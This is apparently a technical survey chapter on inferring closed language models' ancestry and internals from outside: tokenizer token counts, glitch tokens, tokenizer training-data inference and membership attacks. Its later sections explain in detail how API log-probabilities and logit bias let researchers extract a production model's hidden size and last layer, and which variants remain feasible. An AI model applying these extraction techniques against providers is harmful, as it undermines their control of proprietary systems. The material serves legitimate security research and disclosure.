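Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) is more definite. It states that Gemma 4 uses "the same tokenizer" as Gemini, with 262,000 entries, but it cites the Gemini 2.5 report. The announcement compares Gemma 4 with Gemini 3, and neither document establishes that Gemini 3 has this tokenizer. Google DeepMind also says that it trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 from scratch, which, taken literally, means that this model does not descend from Gemini's weights. It makes no such statement about the 31-billion-parameter model, which researchers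 may prefer as a proxy because it is the largest.

According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, Gemini 3 Pro is a mixture of experts. Only one of the five Gemma 4 models is, and it is not the largest. This refutes the claim that Gemini 3 Pro and the largest Gemma 4 model have the same architecture, but it doesn't refute the stronger claims.

Distillation is harder to trace. Google DeepMind describes Gemma 4's initial training as "similar" to Gemma 3's. The Gemma 3 report (2025) says that those models learned to match the probabilities of a teacher model, which the report does not name. A Gemini model would be an obvious candidate, but linking Gemma 4 to Gemini this way requires assuming both that Gemma 4 also had a teacher and that the teacher was a Gemini model.

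Google's model cards sometimes disclose whether a model was built from an earlier one. Under "Model dependencies" in the card for Gemini Robotics ER 2, a robotics model, Google DeepMind (2026) states that the model is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the same entry for Gemini 3 Pro, Google says that the model is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. This rules out starting from an earlier model's weights, but Gemini 3 Pro could still have been trained on another model's outputs.

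### Leaks and the miqu case

In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. People who tried it found it answered much like Mistral Medium, which Mistral offered only through an API. On 31 January Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked one of the company's models. He described it as a quantised version of an old model that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2.

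Before Mensch's statement, the evidence was a resemblance in behaviour. His statement provided good evidence that miqu and Llama 2 had a common ancestry. It was credible because it didn't help the reputation of a company that sold its own models, and because anyone could compare the leaked weights with Meta's, allowing for small quantisation errors. But Mensch did not say that miqu was Mistral Medium. He had a commercial reason to call the leaked model old, though it may also have been true. A researcher who wanted to use Llama 2 as a proxy for Mistral Medium still had to show that the model behind the API descended from the leaked one.

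An unconfirmed leak is best treated as a hypothesis, even though some leaks are accurate. OpenAI's announcement of gpt-oss includes a demonstration in which the model searches the web for leaked details about itself. It finds an article that gives 36 layers and 128 experts with four active, which matches the model card. Before the release, though, a reader of that article could not have known whether those numbers were a real leak or a good guess.

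### Grading a disclosure

How much a developer's statement is worth depends partly on whether it is specific enough to be false, whether it concerns a particular model version or a whole family, whether an outsider can check it, and what the developer gains if people believe it.

| Statement | Specific? | Version or family | Outside check | Gain for the developer | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
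| gpt-oss extends the tokenizer of GPT-4o and o4-mini | yes | named models | published vocabulary and API token counts | little | nearly the same tokenizer |
| gpt-oss had reinforcement learning similar to o3's | no | named model | none | o3's reputation | some shared training methods |
| Gemma 4 has Gemini 2.5's tokenizer | yes | family | published vocabulary and API token counts | little | same tokenizer |
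| Gemma 4 is built from the same technology as Gemini 3 | no | family | none | Gemini's reputation | none of the six claims |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash | yes | named models | indirect, from outputs | some of Gemini's reputation | common ancestry |
| Mistral retrained the leaked model from Llama 2 | mostly; no model size given | leaked model | comparison of weights | none | common ancestry of miqu and Llama 2 |

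A statement too vague to be false is uninformative even if the developer is honest. If a statement is specific but nobody can check it, its value depends on the developer's incentives, so an admission that hurts the company deserves more trust than an advertising claim. Once an outsider has checked a statement, the developer's incentives hardly matter.

A good grade applies only to the models named in the statement. Someone who wants to use Gemma 4 as a proxy for Gemini 4 Argon cannot rely on the Gemma 4 report's sentence about the tokenizer, because that sentence cites a Gemini report from 2025. They would need Argon's own documentation or a test through the API to find out whether Argon still uses that tokenizer.

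## Comparing tokenizers and glitch tokens

A researcher can test through the API whether Gemini 4 Argon still uses Gemma 4's tokenizer by comparing token counts. Strings that would give different counts under different tokenizers are hard to find, because tokenizers from unrelated companies give the same counts for much ordinary text.

### Byte-pair encoding

Nearly all current language models get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding, which builds it from a sample of text. The algorithm starts with single characters (strictly, bytes) and merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often within words into a new token. It then repeats this on the merged text until the vocabulary is as large as the developer wants.

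Suppose the sample contains "hat" five times, "that" four times and "than" three times. The pair h + a occurs 12 times, more than any other, so the first merge creates "ha". Now ha + t occurs nine times and t + ha seven times, so the second merge creates "hat". The third joins t + hat into "that". The finished tokenizer consists of these three merges and applies them in order to new text. It turns "that" into one token and "than" into three.

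If the sample had contained "hat" three times and "than" five times, the first merge would have been the same, but the next two would have created "tha" and "than".

| Word | First tokenizer | Second tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| hat | hat (1 token) | ha, t (2) |
| that | that (1) | tha, t (2) |
| than | t, ha, n (3) | than (1) |
| tan | t, a, n (3) | t, a, n (3) |

Someone who saw only the counts could tell these tokenizers apart with any of the first three words, but not with "tan".

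Real vocabularies have between about 30,000 and more than 250,000 tokens. Developers can copy a published list of merges instead of learning their own. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Data Mixture Inference* that the first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer are the same as those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and that Meta added another 27,744. Most of the added merges are for code and languages other than English, so the two tokenizers probably give the same token counts for most English sentences. This overlap doesn't show that Llama 3 is a version of GPT-3.5.

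### Counting tokens through an API

The count that an API returns includes any system prompt and formatting that the provider adds. Subtraction removes them. The researcher sends a short baseline prompt, then the same prompt with a test string x attached:

n(x) = count(baseline + x) − count(baseline)

If the API returns a count of 2,014 tokens for "Hello" and 2,018 for "Hello elephant", then " elephant" takes four tokens, whatever the size of the hidden prompt. The researcher can then run published tokenizers on " elephant" and see which also split it into four.

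This works only if the provider adds the same amount of text both times, so the researcher should repeat the baseline occasionally. The end of the baseline can also merge with the start of the test string, so the researcher should run the published tokenizers on both full prompts and subtract the token counts in the same way.

### Pony Alpha

On 6 February 2026 OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies, listed a new model, Pony Alpha, without naming its developer. *Identifying Pony Alpha* (2026), a blog post, compares the model's token counts on 17 strings with those of four published tokenizers. The counts from the tokenizer for GLM-4, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched on 16 strings, compared with 11 for Qwen 2.5 and 10 each for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.

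GLM-4's tokenizer matched Pony Alpha's token count on 16 of 17 strings, but six of those strings, including "Hello, world!" and a line about a quick brown fox, could not help distinguish between the four tokenizers because all of them matched. On the other 11, GLM-4 matched 10, Qwen five, and DeepSeek and Llama four each.

| String | Pony Alpha | GLM-4 | Qwen 2.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
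| "Hello, world!" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A Russian greeting | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| A run of 15 digits | 9 | 9 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Two control markers used by GLM models | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Three animal emoji | 7 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 9 |

Only the digits and the control markers match GLM-4 and no other tokenizer tested. The markers are the best evidence, because a tokenizer treats such a marker as one token only if the developer has put it in the vocabulary, and a company with no connection to GLM would have little reason to do so. The markers therefore count against the many tokenizers that the post did not try, whereas the Russian greeting only rules out Qwen and Llama.

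The emoji string fits none of the four. *Identifying Pony Alpha* suggests that Zhipu had slightly updated its tokenizer, and takes this as support for the idea that the model was new. This is too generous, because a match on the emoji would surely also have counted in favour of a GLM model, and an observation can't support a hypothesis whichever way it turns out. Taken at face value, the mismatch refutes the claim that Pony Alpha had exactly GLM-4's tokenizer, but leaves open the weaker claim that it had a closely related one. *Identifying Pony Alpha* also states its main finding as this weaker claim, before guessing that the model was the forthcoming GLM-5.

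The guess was apparently right. Zhipu released GLM-5 on 11 February, and CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, presented the release as the answer to the mystery. Kilo's *The Secret is Out*, an announcement from a company that offered GLM-5 in its coding tool, states that the mystery model was GLM-5. Both confirmations are second-hand, but GLM-5 is an open model, so anyone can now run its tokenizer on the three emoji and see whether it gives a count of seven, which would explain the one mismatch.

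Token counts alone could not have distinguished GLM-5 from an improved GLM-4. That identification depended on rumours that GLM-5 would appear in February. According to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*, the model also called itself GLM under certain prompts and wrote in the style of the series.

Similar evidence identified another anonymous model, Ox Alpha, in August 2026. TinyFish's *221000 developers sent their code to a model* reports that Ox Alpha matched GLM-5.3 on 30 of 30 tokenizer tests, and that an error code and an error trace also pointed to Zhipu. The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu*, which credits Bloomberg, reports that this time the developer confirmed the identification, acknowledging Ox Alpha as a new version of GLM. These two successes can't establish an error rate, because people tend to write about identifications that worked.

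### Token counts as a test of model family

Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, set a rule in advance and measured its error rates on new models. The test used 24 pairs of models available through OpenRouter. In half of the pairs, both models came from the same named family, such as two sizes of Gemma 4, and in the other half they came from different families. Each model received the same 30 texts in three separate rounds. The texts ranged from English and Chinese to code, emoji and web addresses.

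Chen's score does not require a published tokenizer. For each text, it takes the difference between the two models' token counts. If the models have the same tokenizer and differ only in the length of a hidden prompt, this difference will be the same for every text. The score is the share of texts that show the most common difference.

The rule correctly classified all 12 pairs that Chen used to develop it. Pairs from the same family scored between 0.79 and 1.00 on average, and pairs from different families between 0.27 and 0.53. Chen set the threshold at 0.725, between the two ranges, and froze it before looking at the other 12 pairs.

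Only six of these gave usable counts in all three rounds. The others failed because of rate limits, a data-policy restriction, or Gemini replies that omitted the count. Chen rightly treats these failures as missing data, not as evidence that the models differ. Google's API reports token counts, so querying it directly may lose fewer pairs.

Of the six pairs, the rule recognised two of the four same-family pairs and correctly separated both different-family pairs. With so few pairs, these rates are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 15% to 85% for same-family pairs and 34% to 100% for different-family pairs. The rule missed Qwen 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B, which scored 0.54, barely above the highest score for unrelated models in the development set. It also missed two dated versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro, which scored 0.43, although the undated versions had scored 0.79 during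 development.

Chen cannot tell what caused the misses. The developers may have changed the tokenizer or the chat format, or OpenRouter may have sent the requests to providers that count tokens differently. Scores also varied between rounds for the same models. One pair of Qwen3 models scored 1.00 in two rounds and 0.67 in the third, so a researcher who had run only the third round would have concluded that the two models were unrelated.

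The deeper problem is that models in the same family can have different tokenizers, because developers change tokenizers within a product line. Unrelated models can also share a tokenizer, because developers borrow them from one another, and two usable different-family pairs are far too few to show how often that happens. Chen's family labels are only product names, so even a perfect score would have shown that token counts predict what companies call their models, not that the models have common ancestry.

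Token counts work well for testing the narrower claim. To check OpenAI's statement that the tokenizer of gpt-oss extends GPT-4o's, a researcher can run gpt-oss's tokenizer and several rivals over a large collection of text, keep the strings on which they disagree, and send only those to GPT-4o, because twenty such strings provide more evidence than a thousand English sentences.

### How glitch tokens arise

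Token counts show how a target model divides text. Glitch tokens can also show something about its training data, because they result from a mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model.

For example, the first toy tokenizer has "ha" in its vocabulary, but it encodes "hat" and "that" as single tokens, so "ha" appears only in words like "than". If the developer trains a model on text that contains "hat" and "that" but not "than", the token "ha" never occurs in training, and the model learns nothing about it. When a user later types "than", the input includes an ID that has no learned meaning for the model.

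Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found such leftovers in every model they tested, usually making up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has a token for " TheNitrome", a fragment of the username TheNitromeFan. They traced several long tokens in StarCoder2, an open model for writing code, to one document that repeats mock Latin to show how long a variable name can be, so a single odd file can be enough to put a string in the vocabulary.

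Land and Bartolo look for glitch tokens in the model's weights. Most models have separate input and last-layer vectors for each token. The input vector gets a useful update only when the token occurs in the training text. Many developers also apply weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every training step, so the input vector of an unused token drifts towards zero.

The last layer behaves differently. At every step, training lowers the scores of all the tokens that did not come next. A token that never comes next is only ever pushed down, along with all the others like it, so their vectors end up pointing in much the same direction. Land and Bartolo average the vectors of some tokens that they know to be unused, such as reserved placeholders, and call the result u_ref. They then measure how far each token's vector uₜ points away from it:

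distance(t) = 1 − (uₜ · u_ref) / (|uₜ| |u_ref|)

A token is suspect if its distance is small. To confirm a suspect, they give the model repetitive prompts that would make it almost certain to produce a normal token, and check whether the suspect token's probability stays below 1%. They test only the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary. They used OLMo, a model whose training data is public, to check how many failing tokens this misses. The measures correlated closely with how often each token had occurred in training, and the top 2% included more than 90% of the tokens that failed when they tested the whole vocabulary.

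Someone without the target's weights has to find candidate glitch tokens elsewhere and ask the target to repeat them. Land and Bartolo took candidates from Claude 2's published tokenizer by looking for long tokens that were part of even longer ones. Some of these acted as glitch tokens in Claude 2.1, but none did in Claude 3, which fits a note in Anthropic's code that the tokenizer had changed. They also found that Mistral Medium could not repeat strings that are typically glitch tokens in Llama 2. This fits the leak that linked the two models, and it is stronger evidence than it would be for most companies, because Mistral had its own tokenizer and the obvious reason to use Llama 2's instead would be that the model started from Llama 2's weights.

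If the target repeats every suspected glitch token correctly, the result is weaker evidence. The target may use a different tokenizer, or it may use the same one and have seen those strings in training.

### GPT-5 and gpt-oss

The release of gpt-oss let outsiders use an open model's weights to pick candidate glitch tokens for OpenAI's closed models. An experiment from September 2025 did this for GPT-5, on the assumption that GPT-5 had kept GPT-4o's vocabulary. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 replied with a word that apparently means "people" in Malayalam.

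For the main test, the experimenter chose the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest input vectors in gpt-oss. These were mostly phrases from gambling and pornography sites. Land and Bartolo's first clue would suggest looking for short vectors instead, but the tokens with very short vectors were nearly all reserved placeholders and stray bytes, which are little use in a prompt. The experimenter could not firmly explain why such odd tokens as the gambling and pornography phrases had long vectors.

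Three GPT-5 models (full, mini and nano) and both sizes of gpt-oss each had to translate every token into English and name its language, four times per token. Claude 4, the control, always answered correctly, so the phrases are not hard to translate for a model that presumably splits them into more familiar pieces.

The published results have 49 rows, not 50. They show whether each model was right in all four attempts, in two or three, in one or in none. Counting a token as recognised if the model was right at least twice gives this comparison:

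| | gpt-oss-120b recognised it | gpt-oss-120b did not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 recognised it | 14 | 14 |
| GPT-5 did not | 2 | 19 |

The two models agree on 33 of the 49 rows. If each had recognised the same number of tokens but independently of the other, they would have agreed on about 23. So there is a real association, and it does not depend on the cut-off. If one correct answer is enough to count as recognition, they agree on 34.

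By the same count, GPT-5 agrees with GPT-5 mini on 31 rows and with GPT-5 nano on 35, while the two gpt-oss models agree with each other on 38. GPT-5 is about as similar to gpt-oss-120b as to the smaller GPT-5 models. This similarity may not mean that the models are related, because some of these phrases are more common on the web than others, and any model with this vocabulary would be more likely to get the common ones right. The experiment provides some evidence for this explanation. The GPT models gave more correct answers for tokens with more search hits on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with a rank correlation of 0.45.

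The measurement may also be noisy. One token, an invitation code for a lottery site, appears twice in the table. GPT-5 was right two or three times out of four in one row and never in the other. The rows may be different tokens that look the same in print, such as versions with and without a leading space. If they are the same token, four attempts are too few to establish whether GPT-5 knows a token, and some of the 16 disagreements between the models may be due to chance.

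Most importantly, the experiment lacks a control model that another developer trained separately with OpenAI's vocabulary. The comparison with Claude shows how a model performs without that vocabulary, but not how much agreement the vocabulary alone would produce. If an unrelated model with the vocabulary also agreed with GPT-5 on 33 rows, the agreement would not be evidence that GPT-5 and gpt-oss learned from the same data.

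Scoring the answers only as right or wrong also discards the most distinctive evidence, the specific wrong answers the models give. Two models may fail on the same token just because it is rare, but rarity would be a much poorer explanation if gpt-oss replaced the Abkhaz word with the same Malayalam one.

### One vocabulary, different glitch tokens

Several developers have trained models with the same older tokenizers, which gives an idea of what the missing control might look like. Land and Bartolo's results include two such groups of models.

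| Tokenizer | Model | Confirmed glitch tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 of 999 suspects |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | 14 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 | 178 of 993 |

GPT-J and Phi-2 are independent models, yet both fail on " SolidGoldMagikarp", the username that made glitch tokens famous. GPT-2 does not, probably because its training text was closer to the text used to build the tokenizer. The shared failure suggests that GPT-J and Phi-2 lacked the same text in training, but it does not show that they trained on the same data.

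GPT-NeoX and Pythia share a tokenizer built from the Pile, and both were trained on that same collection of text. They have few glitch tokens, and Land and Bartolo give the same examples for both. OLMo uses the same tokenizer but was trained on other data, and it has more than ten times as many. The pattern of glitch tokens therefore depends on training data. Matching patterns are not a sign of common ancestry, however. GPT-NeoX has three times as many parameters as the Pythia model they tested, so neither is a further-trained copy of the other.

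Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, compared whole sets of glitch tokens between models. They asked seven models to repeat, spell and give the length of each token in their vocabularies, and counted a token as a glitch if the model failed any of these tasks. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2, which have the same tokenizer, shared 1,070 glitch tokens, an overlap of 34%. The larger model's glitch tokens had a 42% overlap with those of Vicuna-13B, a fine-tuned Llama model. The overlap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which also share a tokenizer, was 65%.

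Li and colleagues describe the two Llama 2 models as trained on the same dataset, so the overlap in glitch tokens can evidently be as low as 34% without any difference in data. These numbers therefore don't establish that models with the same tokenizer but different training data have different glitch tokens.

Much of the mismatch may come from the test, which catches ordinary mistakes as well as true glitch tokens. For example, GPT-3.5 misspelled "hierarchy", and the larger Llama repeated the German "wurden" as "werden". If the overlap is the number of shared tokens divided by the number that either model failed, the two Llama models together failed on about 3,200 tokens, a tenth of their vocabulary. Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 glitch tokens in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Small models make many scattered errors, and these will seldom match even when the models have learned from the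 same text. The higher overlap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 might mean that OpenAI trained them on similar data, or only that better models make fewer such errors.

Testing whether a target and a proxy share a vocabulary is easier than testing whether they share training data. If the target cannot repeat strings that are glitch tokens in the proxy, and models with other vocabularies can, the target very probably has those strings as single tokens. This mostly confirms what token counts would show, so the two results should not count as independent evidence. A claim about shared training data needs evidence that the target and proxy know and fail on the same tokens more consistently than separately trained models with that vocabulary do. Nobody has yet shown this for GPT-5 and gpt-oss.

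### What a tokenizer shows about its training data

A list of merges contains information about the text that produced it. In the first toy tokenizer, the second merge was ha + t, not t + ha. The pair ha + t occurs in "hat" and "that", and t + ha occurs in "that" and "than", so "hat" must have been at least as common as "than" in the sample.

Hayase and colleagues apply this reasoning to thousands of merges at once. They collect sample texts for each category of interest, such as French or computer code, and count how often each pair of tokens occurs in them. At every step, the pair that the tokenizer merged must have been the most common in the mixture:

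Σᵢ αᵢ · countᵢ(merged pair) ≥ Σᵢ αᵢ · countᵢ(any other pair)

Here αᵢ is the unknown share of category i. The method finds the shares that violate these inequalities least. The typical error was around 0.02 percentage points on tokenizers that Hayase and colleagues trained on mixtures of five languages. It was between one and two points for five kinds of English text, which have much more vocabulary in common.

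Hayase and colleagues estimate that 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English, compared with 3% for GPT-3.5's, and that code made up over half of the text used to train the tokenizer of Claude 1 and 2. The models themselves may have been trained on a different mix of text, and the first Llama probably was. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of that model's training data, whereas Hayase and colleagues estimate 23% for its tokenizer.

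Two later studies test ways to tell whether a particular website was in a tokenizer's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) trained tokenizers on half of a set of 4,133 websites and tried to identify which half. Their best method trains 96 more tokenizers, some with a given website and some without, then checks whether the target's vocabulary contains the unusual tokens that tend to appear only when that website is included. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, a website from the training half scored higher than one from the other half 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

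Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, raised this to 87.5% on the same benchmark with at most 20 further tokenizers. They measure how much of a website's text consists of tokens that are rare in other tokenizers' vocabularies. Common strings would have become tokens anyway, so only rare ones can show that the website affected the vocabulary. The order of the merges, which Hayase and colleagues use to estimate broad proportions, was almost useless for detecting single websites.

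When the newer method is set to wrongly flag 1% of the websites outside the training half, it finds only 37% of those inside it. Both studies also tested tokenizers that the researchers had trained themselves, so they knew the training procedure and had more text of the same kind. Someone investigating a commercial tokenizer would have to guess the procedure and what kind of text was used.

These methods are of limited use for judging a proxy. They need the tokenizer's list of merges, which Anthropic has not published since Claude 2. If the target and the proxy share a tokenizer, they also share that list, so it can't show whether the models trained on any of the same data. Evidence of shared data would require two tokenizers that their developers trained separately, and even then it would concern the text samples used to train the tokenizers, not the data used to train the models.

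### Why this evidence stops short of the mechanism

A tokenizer splits text into tokens before the model's computation begins. If someone replaced every weight in gpt-oss with a random number, the model would produce gibberish, but its token count for any given text would stay the same. Two models whose token counts match perfectly could therefore still have entirely different mechanisms.

Glitch tokens depend on the weights, but mainly on the vectors of tokens that rarely appeared in training. In gpt-oss-120b, the input and last-layer vectors for the entire vocabulary make up 1% of the parameters, and glitch tokens account for a small part of that. The attention heads and other components that would make up a circuit are in the layers between, and how they process familiar words can't be inferred from how the model handles a glitch token such as a lottery advertisement.

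A matching tokenizer makes later comparisons between the models cleaner. If both models split a prompt at the same places, deleting a sentence removes the same tokens from each, and the log-odds of "yes" against "no" refer to the same two tokens. If the tokenizers differ, part of any difference between the models' responses may come from how each tokenizer split the text.

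## Recovering the size and weights of the last layer

Token counts and glitch tokens reveal little about a model's weights, but outsiders have recovered a closed model's last layer almost exactly. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted this layer from two of OpenAI's models for less than $20 and found the hidden size of three more. Providers have since closed off the access this required, so the results are mainly useful for judging how much evidence a known hidden size or last layer would provide.

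### Why logits reveal the hidden size

A token's logit is the dot product of the final hidden vector z and that token's vector in the last layer. If z has only two coordinates, the logits cannot vary freely from prompt to prompt, however many tokens there are. To see this, take the toy model with hidden size 2 and add the tokens "never", with vector (0, 2), and "sure", with vector (1, 2), so that the vocabulary has five tokens. Three prompts might give these logits:

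| Prompt | Final hidden vector | yes | no | maybe | never | sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| C | (3, 0) | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

An outsider who sees only the logits can still notice that row C is the sum of rows A and B. Any vector with two coordinates is a weighted sum of (2, 1) and (1, −1), so the logits for any other prompt are a sum of rows A and B with the same weights. The number of independent rows (the rank of the table) therefore stops growing when it reaches the hidden size.

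Real logits contain rounding errors, so no row is exactly a weighted sum of the others. Carlini and colleagues handle this with singular value decomposition, which rewrites a table as a sum of independent patterns and gives each a singular value that measures its size. The toy table has singular values of 10.7, 3.8 and 0. If a rounding error turned the 6 into 6.01, the last value would be about 0.004 instead of 0. The hidden size is the number of singular values before the steepest proportional drop.

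The method needs more prompts than the hidden size. With only prompts A and B, the table would have two independent rows whether the hidden size was 2 or 2,000. The method also needs logits for more tokens than the hidden size, but not for the whole vocabulary.

APIs return log-probabilities, which differ from logits by a constant C for each prompt. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) presents nearly the same method, developed at the same time, and cancels the constant by subtracting each row's average. Row A becomes 2, 0, −2, −1, 1, and row B stays the same because its average is already 0. Row C becomes 3, 0, 0, −3, 0, which is still the sum of the other two.

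### The last layer in unknown coordinates

The columns of the same table contain the last layer in disguise. Reading down the column for "yes" in rows A and B gives (5, 1), and the other tokens give (3, 0), (1, 2), (2, −2) and (4, −1). Each pair is the token's true vector multiplied by the same matrix G:

recovered last layer = U G

Here U is the true last layer, and the columns of G are the hidden vectors for prompts A and B. The outsider does not know these vectors. The singular value decomposition gives a matrix of the same form, but it uses all the prompts, so rounding errors affect it less.

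Multiplying by G preserves some relations between the token vectors, such as sums, but not the angles between them. The vectors for "maybe" and "never" add up to the vector for "no" in both the true last layer and the recovered one. The vectors for "no" and "maybe", however, are 90 degrees apart in the true layer and about 63 degrees apart in the recovered one.

More queries cannot fully remove the uncertainty about G. Carlini and colleagues prove that a developer could rotate the token vectors, adjust the layers below to match, and leave every output unchanged. They also show that the uncertainty can in principle be narrowed to a rotation or reflection, because the model rescales its hidden vector just before the last layer, and other changes of coordinates would interfere with the rescaling. Rotations and reflections preserve lengths and angles, so narrowing the uncertainty this far would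 reveal the geometry of the token vectors. However, Carlini and colleagues have no efficient algorithm for doing so.

### Results on open models

Carlini and colleagues first tried the method on open models, where they could check the answers. The error in the last column is what remains after fitting the best possible G. Randomly initialised weights would give an error of about 0.02.

| Model | Nominal hidden size | Measured | Error in the last layer |
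|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 | 0.0004 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 | 0.0006 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 | 0.00003 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00004 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00008 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 | 0.00005 |

The method measured a hidden size of 757 for GPT-2 Small, whose published size is 768. Across 10,000 queries, the model's final hidden vectors varied in only 757 directions at its normal numerical precision. At higher precision they varied in all 768, but only very slightly in about a dozen of them. The method therefore measures how many directions a model uses, which can be fewer than its published hidden size.

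The rescaling step explains the measurements that are one too low. LayerNorm, a common version of this step, first subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates, which removes one direction. RMSNorm, the main alternative, skips this subtraction. Most models with LayerNorm then add a constant vector that restores the missing direction, but subtracting the average output over all prompts removes it again. After subtracting the average output, Carlini and colleagues found a direction missing in GPT-2 and Pythia but not in LLaMA, which uses RMSNorm. They also found one missing in ada and babbage, two small OpenAI models of the GPT-3 generation.

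### Results on OpenAI's models

With OpenAI's permission, they then measured five models that were available on 1 January 2024.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding it | Cost of extracting the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

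OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were exactly right. This is one of the few cases where someone has checked an inference about a closed model against the truth. At OpenAI's request, Carlini and colleagues did not publish the sizes of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models. They extracted the last layer only from ada and babbage.

Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate of about 4,096 for the hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo. In February 2024, they collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from the version labelled 0125, and the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They settled on 4,096 because hidden sizes are traditionally powers of two and faulty outputs can only make a model look wider. About 500 faulty outputs would make a model with hidden size 4,096 look like one with 4,600.

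The measurement is thus better evidence that the hidden size was at most about 4,650 than that it was 4,096. Developers do not always choose powers of two. For example, babbage-002 has a hidden size of 1,536, which is 3 × 512. Similarly, 4,608 is 9 × 512, and it falls inside the measured range without assuming that any outputs were faulty.

Finlayson and colleagues also guessed that the model had about 7 billion active parameters, because most known models with a hidden size of 4,096 do. They warned that the total could be much higher if the model was a mixture of experts. The two gpt-oss models, for example, have the same hidden size, but the larger one has more than five times as many parameters.

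### How the providers responded

Extraction was cheap because OpenAI and Google let users combine log-probabilities with logit bias. A user could collect the full set of logits by using the bias to raise each token into the top-K list in turn, then subtracting it.

Carlini and colleagues give the disclosure timeline in a blog post with the same title as their paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They notified the affected providers in December 2023 and gave them the customary 90 days to respond before publishing. Google changed its API first, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both restricted the use of log-probabilities together with logit bias, which made extraction much more expensive but not impossible. Developers noticed that OpenAI's API now returned log-probabilities calculated before the bias was applied. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models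 were not vulnerable.

Without logit bias, even twenty log-probabilities per prompt are too few, because a table of logits needs thousands per prompt and the top twenty tokens change from one prompt to the next. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) describes what a top-K list leaves undetermined. If the listed tokens have 99% of the probability, the user knows that the other tokens have 1% in total, but not how much each one has.

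### What is still recoverable in 2026

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most general recent attempt. It assumes an API that returns only the log-probability of each token it generates. On 32 open models, its estimates of the hidden size were off by 23% on average. Four were exact and twelve were within 10%. For the larger models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, the average error was about 40%. Given the right hidden size, the method could also estimate the number of layers and parameters to within about 53% for models with at least 3 billion parameters.

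An error of 23% on a hidden size of 4,096 means an estimate of roughly 3,150 or 5,040, so estimates like these can't establish that a target and a proxy have the same hidden size. Ellis and colleagues' method also needed 12 to 190 times as many tokens as Carlini and colleagues' method, typically about 400 billion per model, which would cost $40,000 even at ten cents per million tokens. For some models, including Llama 3.1-8B, even their largest sample was too small, and the estimate came out far too low. Ellis and colleagues did not test any closed model, and Claude and GPT-6 Astra do not return the log-probabilities that their method needs.

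In principle, the last layer can also be recovered without log-probabilities. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, recovered an approximate last layer of Pythia 70M using only the order of its tokens by probability. But this requires rankings far longer than a top-20 list. When they cut the rankings off after the top K tokens, the recovered matrix was no closer to the true last layer than the last layer of a different Pythia model until K reached about 16,000.

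However, twenty log-probabilities are enough to find the numerical format of the logits. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, uses the fact that each format can store only certain numbers. In the 16-bit format BF16, for example, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so if all the logits are in that range, the log-probabilities must differ by multiples of 0.125. Zhang and colleagues search for a constant that turns the log-probabilities back into values the format can store. They found BF16 logits in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and the more precise FP32 in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0.

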